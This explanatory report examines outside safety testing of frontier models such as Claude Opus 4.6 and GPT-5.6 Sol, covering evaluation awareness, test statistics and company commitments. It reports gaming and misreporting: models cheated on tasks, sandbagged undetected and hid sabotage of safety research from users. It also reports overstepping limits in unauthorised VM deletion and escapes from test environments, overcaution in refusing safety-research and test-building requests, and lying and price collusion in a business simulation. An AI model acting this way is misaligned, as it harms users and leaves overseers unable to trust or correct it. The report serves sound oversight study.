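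In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant case of the model working against the people it was supposed to serve. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", or "verbalised evaluation awareness" when the model puts it into words.

A model that believes it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic published an explanation co-written with Apollo in the model's system card. The two organisations agreed that nobody should treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

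Apollo was honest to say that it could not reach a verdict. It could have reported only that it had found no egregious misalignment, which many readers would have taken as clearance. But the lack of a verdict did not delay Anthropic's release of the model.

Anthropic later cited outside testing when it argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. According to a review that March by METR (2026), one of Anthropic's general claims was that its alignment assessment, including external testing, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Apollo's tests cannot support that claim, so the outside evidence on this point came mainly from UK AISI.

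### Three days, one week and a vending machine

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It mainly tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it for that work, and found no instance of sabotage. It later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

UK AISI could report a result where Apollo could not, partly because it asked a narrower question and listed what its tests had not ruled out. The model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. UK AISI had tested only for research sabotage, in a limited number of scenarios. It too warned that evaluation awareness complicated the results.

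One of UK AISI's findings did lead to a documented change. UK AISI had found that Anthropic's previous models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, refused about 60% of its requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and worked on it. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of UK AISI's requests, and 14% in Anthropic's own test. The lower refusal rate also made the sabotage test more informative, since a model can't sabotage a task it refuses to do.

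CAISI tested the model's hacking ability over one week. It gave the model hundreds of challenges and had security specialists use it on real tasks. The tests used tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and found previously unknown flaws in open-source and commercial software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers. A week was long enough for a firm answer because a single working discovery shows that the model can find such flaws.

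Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6's business skill by having it run a simulated vending-machine company, and it made more money than any earlier model. It also arranged prices with competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that it could save money by not sending it. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance would count. Anthropic was unsure how much this wording explained the behaviour, and warned customers against giving the model such single-minded goals.

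### Eleven hours or more than 270

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI first offered the models to a few government-approved partners, then released them to the public on 9 July 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of Sol, so there was less doubt than with GPT-5 about which model the results applied to. METR also received the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals.

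METR ran the model on its software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, for example, the model extracted the expected answer from hidden source code. METR calculated the time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
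|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A hypothetical example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, fails one and cheats on five. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the five cheating attempts are excluded, and 90% if they count as successes. With the same steepness as in the worked example for GPT-5 (*k* = 1), the time horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success, or about 11, 64 and 144 hours respectively.

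The estimate is this sensitive because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. After METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). For a model that solves nearly all the shorter tasks, the result depends on those 31. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

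Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut because one was available. METR added that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. It considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own main test contributed little to it, and some of the remaining evidence came from the model's developer.

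Developers also run out of hard tasks. Anthropic stopped using one of its test collections for ruling out dangerous research ability because Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests in it.

### Why visible misbehaviour reassured METR

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes the cheating partly to training intended to make the model more persistent. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour internally. In one incident, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

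OpenAI shared incidents of this kind with METR, which found them somewhat reassuring. The model's bad behaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, so METR thought the company would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

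METR was judging OpenAI's monitoring as well as the model, so there is reason to be more reassured by some misbehaviour than by none, though this can look like an argument that no evidence could defeat. When the monitoring catches an incident, that is evidence that it works at least some of the time. If the incidents stop, an outsider can't tell whether the model has improved or the monitoring has begun to miss things.

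OpenAI again had the right to review METR's report. METR understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the other testers of GPT-5.6 reported

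Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing it with several predecessors and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly, and its accuracy did not fall. A comparison with earlier models is easier to support than a statement about how safe the model is in absolute terms.

UK AISI repeated its sabotage test on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In a harder version, it started the model partway through work in which sabotage had already begun. GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. UK AISI described its results as initial evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage such research. It could read the full reasoning of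 GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the older models, which makes some comparisons less reliable.

UK AISI also saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of the institute's hacking tests, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In METR's tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for cheating. The two organisations used different tasks and presumably different definitions of cheating, so a rate from one set of tests may not apply to another.

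Tests of ability again gave clearer results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the whole attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed two. The gap could be due to chance, since one at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if the two models were equally able. But GPT-5.6 Sol plainly could complete the attack. UK AISI judged that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it was inside them and someone had told it to proceed.

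SecureBio tested two checkpoints and a railfree version, with the biological content filters switched off. The model's best score on the Virology Capabilities Test was 53.5%, while human virologists had averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's questions. It scored 68.3% on another test, World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that it had important weaknesses in judgement and in decisions involving risk. The finding about ability is fairly definite, but a test score can't establish how many people would use the help to cause harm.

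The least reassuring results came from tests of the safeguards. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. These are techniques that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find more like them. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all of their findings before launch. This is compatible with UK AISI's expectation, since fixing every known weakness does not mean that few remain.

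### How long testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models externally. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the cut to competition, particularly from developers of open-weight models such as China's DeepSeek.

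A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported.

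Automation is a fair answer for existing tests, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It would have helped Apollo less in January 2026, when the slow part was inventing experiments the model would not recognise. The strength of OpenAI's answer about checkpoints depends on how much the model changed afterwards, which outsiders usually can't check.

System cards and evaluators' reports give the length of some outside tests:

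| Model | Outside tester | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access a week before release | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | The Decoder, on METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
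| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | At most 12 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month | OpenAI |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to four weeks in less than a year, so these figures don't show a steady decline. METR also had three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as the Financial Times report. The eight people may have been describing other tests, or other testers may have had less time than METR. Most of Anthropic's testing periods in the table are a week or less. Only the red teamers of GPT-5.6 clearly had more than the 20 working days suggested for most such tests in the European Union's code of practice.

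The rows are hard to compare directly, partly because the four red-teaming organisations spent their month attacking safeguards while OpenAI repaired them, which is different work from measuring a model's ability. Companies also don't publish the dates of many testing periods. The GPT-5.6 system card, for example, gives dates for the private red teamers but not for METR, Apollo or SecureBio.

More days of testing would not remove every limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its small capacity may delay some measurements until well after release, and that it may skip some models entirely. The security company Irregular could not give GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exactly the same number of hacking challenges because it did not always have the necessary devices.

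Computing power is also unevenly distributed. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one high-end chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few outsiders could afford that. Yet UK AISI's staff kept finding jailbreaks within hours, so a tester with much less computing power can still contribute if it has skilled people and good access.

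### What 300 clean runs can establish

Some of the uncertainty in these results comes from the limited number of test runs. Suppose a tester gives a model *n* opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

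With 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 runs without failing. So the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but not that it is close to zero. If people used the model for a million tasks a day with the same opportunity to fail, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 daily failures.

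Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many runs. To bring it down to one failure in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 clean runs. If each run takes an hour and the tester can do 20 at once, the first 300 take 15 hours, but 30,000 take 1,500 hours, or about two months of running day and night. In three days, the same tester could complete 1,440 runs and, if all were clean, claim a failure rate below about one in 480.

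A failure rate of one in 480 opportunities may be acceptable for minor faults, but it could be far too high for sabotage or large-scale cyberattacks. A short test can't rule out a rate that high, even if the model never fails during it.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a tester repeats the same six scenarios 50 times each, the total is still 300, but the 1% limit applies only to those six scenarios. The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. UK AISI found that when GPT-5.6 Sol continued sabotage, it usually didn't mention this in its messages to the user, which suggests that a tester without access to its reasoning could miss some failures.

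### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that test runs resemble real use. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the runs in which it believes this provide little information about how it behaves otherwise.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its *n* tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *a*) tests show how it ordinarily behaves, so the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). If it recognises 90% of 300 tests, only 30 count and the limit is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tester learns nothing about its ordinary behaviour.

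To make this correction, a tester has to know *a*, and there is no agreed way to measure it. UK AISI tried three measures on Opus 4.6 and its predecessors:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interactions in which the model mentions being in an evaluation | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked which of two conversations is an evaluation, share it gets right | 62% | 72% | 80% |
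| When shown one evaluation, share it identifies as one | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was much less likely than the older models to mention that it was being tested, but it was better at recognising tests when UK AISI asked it directly. Anthropic also found high rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not state.

For 300 clean runs, the limit stays at about 1% if *a* is 2.3% and rises to 1.8% if *a* is 45.5%. Neither correction is reliable. A model may recognise a test only when asked about it, so 45.5% could be too high. A model may also be most likely to recognise the scenarios that offer an obvious chance to misbehave, in which case the most important runs would be excluded from the count.

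The two-conversation measure is more informative than the single-evaluation one because a model that called every conversation an evaluation would score 100% when shown one evaluation, but only 50% when choosing between an evaluation and a real conversation. Opus 4.6's 80% on the two-conversation measure is therefore good evidence that it could detect a difference.

Levels of verbalised awareness also vary with the test. Apollo saw high levels in Opus 4.6 within days of UK AISI recording 2.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI recorded 3.2% in its ordinary sabotage test and 9% in the harder version, while Apollo recorded 16% in its own tests, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the fall could mean either that the new model was less aware of being tested or that evaluators could see less of its awareness.

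A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI pointed out that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment with no real stakes. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every result is too favourable.

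The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes past conversations, from users who allow it, and has the new model write the final reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about tests or grading in these replies, but did so much more in some of the company's artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks. But past conversations may contain few chances to do anything catastrophic, and an outside tester could repeat the method only with the company's records or help.

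Models can help build more realistic tests, but they sometimes refuse. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write software that would make test prompts harder to recognise, the model declined in at least one case, on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations.

Testers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning to detect evaluation awareness, but this evidence may be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform secretly in evaluations, the model could do so undetected. Evaluators can therefore conclude less when Astra's reasoning does not mention a test than when GPT-5.6 Sol's does not.

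## Company promises since 2023 and who keeps them

Outside testers could examine Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 only because Anthropic and OpenAI let them. Since 2023, developers have repeatedly promised governments that they will have outsiders test their models. The table compares the four main promises.

| Promise | Who signed | Role of outsiders | Before release? | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
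| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, later 16 | Independent experts take part in red teaming | Yes, by implication | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | External red teaming; developers consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Developers must assess risks before release, but outsiders need not take part | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's safety controls | Not specified | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" |
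| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No deadline | None; critics say it lacks teeth |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary commitments. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists the eight that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

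In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to internal and external red teaming, including by "independent domain experts," for all major public releases of the models it covered. They agreed to give particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, and models that could copy themselves. ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-copying months earlier.

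The red-teaming commitment doesn't explicitly require experts to test models before release. But under the introduction, companies have a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and that duty includes external testing. In a later commitment, companies promise to publish the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". A company that brought in experts only after launch would therefore struggle to argue that it had kept its promise.

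The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. They did not apply to a company releasing a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, even if it was the most capable model that company had built. The September version changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes.

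The new wording extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier, but coverage still depended on a model's overall power. If a company released a model that was weaker overall than its best one but better at virology, the commitments would not require outside testing. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), added that red teaming should be consistent with privacy law, regulations and the companies' contracts.

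There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. The White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments remained in place.

### Seoul, 2024

Sixteen companies from a wider range of countries signed the next set of commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, also joined. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

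In some ways the companies promised more than they had in 2023. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training.

The promise about outside evaluations was weaker. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), states that risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". A company could comply by considering existing outside evaluations, without arranging any.

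In a separate passage, the companies promised to follow current best practices, including external red teaming for severe and novel threats. The passage omits the qualifier "as appropriate", but red teaming can be the easier promise to keep. Each member of the GPT-4 panel did a week's work or less, whereas an evaluator such as METR needs a set of tests that takes far longer to build. The Seoul text doesn't specify how much red teaming is enough.

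The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models. A developer could keep this part of the agreement by stating publicly that no outsider was involved. Even that would be useful, because the public would not have to guess whether outsiders had tested the model.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

The next major American promise came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It followed a series of incidents in which models got out of test environments or entered other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord's name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, were not among the six companies.

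The accord has four layers. First, companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, companies must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

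Unlike the Seoul text, this requirement is not qualified by "as appropriate". But the outsider examines the company's controls rather than testing a model. An auditor could review alerts, records and staff procedures without ever prompting a new model. The accord also sets no date for the assessment, so a company could release several models before the first assessment takes place.

Checking controls has an advantage over testing a finished product. The controls must also work during training, so an outsider who examined them might find the kind of weakness that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

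The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signers left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

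On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team can find a problem and still fail to get anyone to act on it. The accord's outside assessor and board committee could help if they hear about such warnings and the company does not control what they do next.

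Six weeks later, on 9 November, the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call was too weak.

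The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another name, argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. This is a good reason to share test results across borders. It also makes it more serious that two of the largest developers and the two leading AI powers did not sign.

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to a further set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted these ten principles for "human-centred" AI after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

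The 2023 commitments are still the companies' clearest promise of outside testing by independent experts for every major release, though they cover a narrow set of models. Later promises added new countries, thresholds and boards, but left companies more freedom to decide whether an outsider tests a particular model before release.

### "As appropriate"

Companies' own policies leave them similar freedom. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

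These qualifiers have legitimate uses. For example, while the White House was asking developers to keep new models from UK AISI, OpenAI could fairly have said that early testing by the institute was not feasible. But OpenAI also sets its own launch dates, and a date chosen to beat a competitor could make outside testing just as infeasible. "As appropriate" is broader, because it lets a company decide that a model does not need outside testing even when testers and time are available.

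A promise to let outsiders test a model also doesn't commit a company to wait for their results. The phrase "as appropriate" did not require Anthropic to give Apollo more time with Claude Opus 4.6.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much these frameworks commit companies to. It scores those of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

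Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would have the final say. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs and still follow their own policies. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

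These scores measure documents, and a company may do more testing than it has promised. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so Stelling and colleagues thought low scores might be natural for a young industry. But they calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. No company has shown that it can follow all of these practices at once, but each is already in at least one company's policy, which makes it harder to blame the low scores on immature science alone.

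A developer could make a more precise promise, such as to give an outside evaluator at least 20 working days with any model that crosses a stated threshold, and to announce publicly if it does not. Anyone could then check the promise against the dates in a system card. By contrast, nobody outside the company can prove that it broke a promise to test "as appropriate", because the company decides what is appropriate.

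### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In the first year after the White House commitments, there was little public sign of outside evaluation before release. METR's team had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but by spring 2024 it seems to have had no special access to any later model.

Google let several outside groups test a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks. The groups had access through a chat window and an API, could lower or switch off the safety filters, and designed their own tests. Google paid them, and some worked full-time while others worked one to three days a week. More outside evaluation followed later that year.

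MIT Technology Review checked on the seven original signers after a year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, the companies had made progress on red teaming and watermarking, but there was less evidence that they were sharing information or reporting publicly.

In a fuller study, Wang and colleagues then divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signers on each. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and considered only material published by the end of 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship model.

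The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple was last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

On red teaming alone, the average was only 35%. Its three indicators came out as follows:

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 of 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
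| External red teaming | 8 of 16 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | 2 of 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Half the companies had shown that outsiders tested their models. Signing early made little difference. Four of the seven July signers met the external indicator, as did four of the eight that signed in September. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection were among the first to promise external red teaming, but about 17 months later their public documents still did not show that they had done it.

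A company can score zero without having broken its promise. It may have used outside testers but published too little about it, or it may have had no model to test, because the July wording did not cover models that trailed the frontier. A point is also limited evidence, because a company earns the same point whether the testing lasted a few days or several months.

The companies disclosed even less about what testers found. Of the eight that met the external indicator, only Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI also met a separate indicator for reporting the adversarial tests they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. The other five showed that outsiders took part but did not explain in their documents how the results affected the release decision.

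Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. They settled the other 117 in discussion with their co-authors, and attributed many of these disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. If specialists disagree this often, an ordinary customer has little hope of telling whether a company has kept its word.

The scores are therefore better for showing broad patterns than for ranking companies with similar scores. Wang and colleagues also give two different averages for how well companies protect their models' weights, 17% in the summary and 23% in the results, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

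The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Joining the Forum may have encouraged good practice, but its members also have the most money and staff for safety work and build the kinds of models the White House wrote the commitments for.

It is even harder to know what the commitments changed. OpenAI had assembled its GPT-4 panel almost a year before it signed, so it could keep this promise without changing its practice. A company that first used outside testers after July 2023 would be better evidence that the promise had an effect, but a score from a single date does not show when a company started.

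Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. They were more skeptical of some companies' own claims of success. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

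### What had changed by the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment a year later, as of December 2025. Their review describes practice without scoring companies. Its nearly 50 authors include staff of METR and Apollo. Many of them work in the field that would grow if their auditing proposals succeeded, and not all of them endorse every claim.

Most outside evaluators still had only ordinary customer access. Only a small group got models early or had any further access. Their contracts were usually confidential and varied. Neither developers nor evaluators typically published a detailed account of how a model might cause the harm they were testing for.

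Outside evaluators also usually tested a system only once. Companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back, so a customer might be using a version that no outsider had examined. A company can do this and still keep most of its promises, because an update may not count as a major release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first examples of the lowest of their four levels of assurance, at which assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to the second level, which gives assessors more access to private information and a wider look at how the company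 manages risk.

### How the developers compare

The next table lists the major promises alongside evidence of outside testing. The last column refers to the government's testing agreements. When three more companies signed in May 2026, The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) described the agreements as a policy shift.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, first signers | Accord, 2026 | Public evidence of outside red teaming by end of 2024 | Agreement with CAISI by May 2026 |
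|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Not shown | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Not scored | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Not scored | No |
| Zhipu.ai | No | Yes | No | Not scored | No |
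| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Not scored | No |

"Not shown" means that Wang and colleagues found too little in the company's public documents, and "not scored" means that the company was outside their study. Outsiders may still have tested the models of a company with either label. An agreement with CAISI lets the government test a company's models but does not show that it tested any particular one.

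Companies that sign promises do not always disclose tests. Meta signed as many of these promises as OpenAI and Anthropic but used outside testers less consistently, according to Brundage and colleagues.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the most about individual releases. In their system cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both named outside testers and reported findings, though OpenAI left out more of the testing dates.

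Google DeepMind uses outside testers but often doesn't name them. In 2024, for instance, it described the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as coming from academia, civil society and business, with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons. Readers who don't know who the testers are cannot ask them whether the company summarised their work fairly, find out who else pays them, or check whether they had enough time. Brundage and colleagues add that other developers cannot hire a good tester if they don't know who it is.

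Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, but a company could have shown a model to a domestic laboratory or ministry without announcing it.

Comparisons like these can be unfair to the more open companies. People can criticise Anthropic for giving UK AISI three working days with Opus 4.6 because Anthropic published the figure, but they can't make the same criticism of a developer that discloses nothing. This gives companies a reason to disclose less, unless customers and officials treat silence itself as a bad sign.

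### The case for leaving it to developers

The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should choose when and how outsiders test their models. It recommends testing at "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking into account the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk.

Part of its case is that good assessors are scarce. Suppose evaluators can do 60 weeks of work in a year when developers release 30 models. If they divide their time equally, each model gets two weeks, which is seldom long enough to design new tests. If they skip the 20 least worrying models, the other ten get six weeks each. A rule that treated all releases alike could therefore leave the most dangerous models less thoroughly tested.

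The Forum also thinks different models need different kinds of assessment. If a model is far from any dangerous threshold, an outsider may only need to confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, for example by repeating some of them, reviewing their design, or checking whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. If a model is near or past a threshold, outsiders may also need to run their own tests and attack its safeguards. In specialised subjects, a developer may only need experts to help design better tests.

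The Forum says internal teams know their systems best, so outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. Because access can expose secrets, the Forum wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive material and to receive only what they need.

Most of this is reasonable, and critics accept some of it. Brundage and colleagues also want the depth of an audit to depend on its purpose, and worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. The disagreement is mainly about who should exercise that discretion and whether anyone else can check the result.

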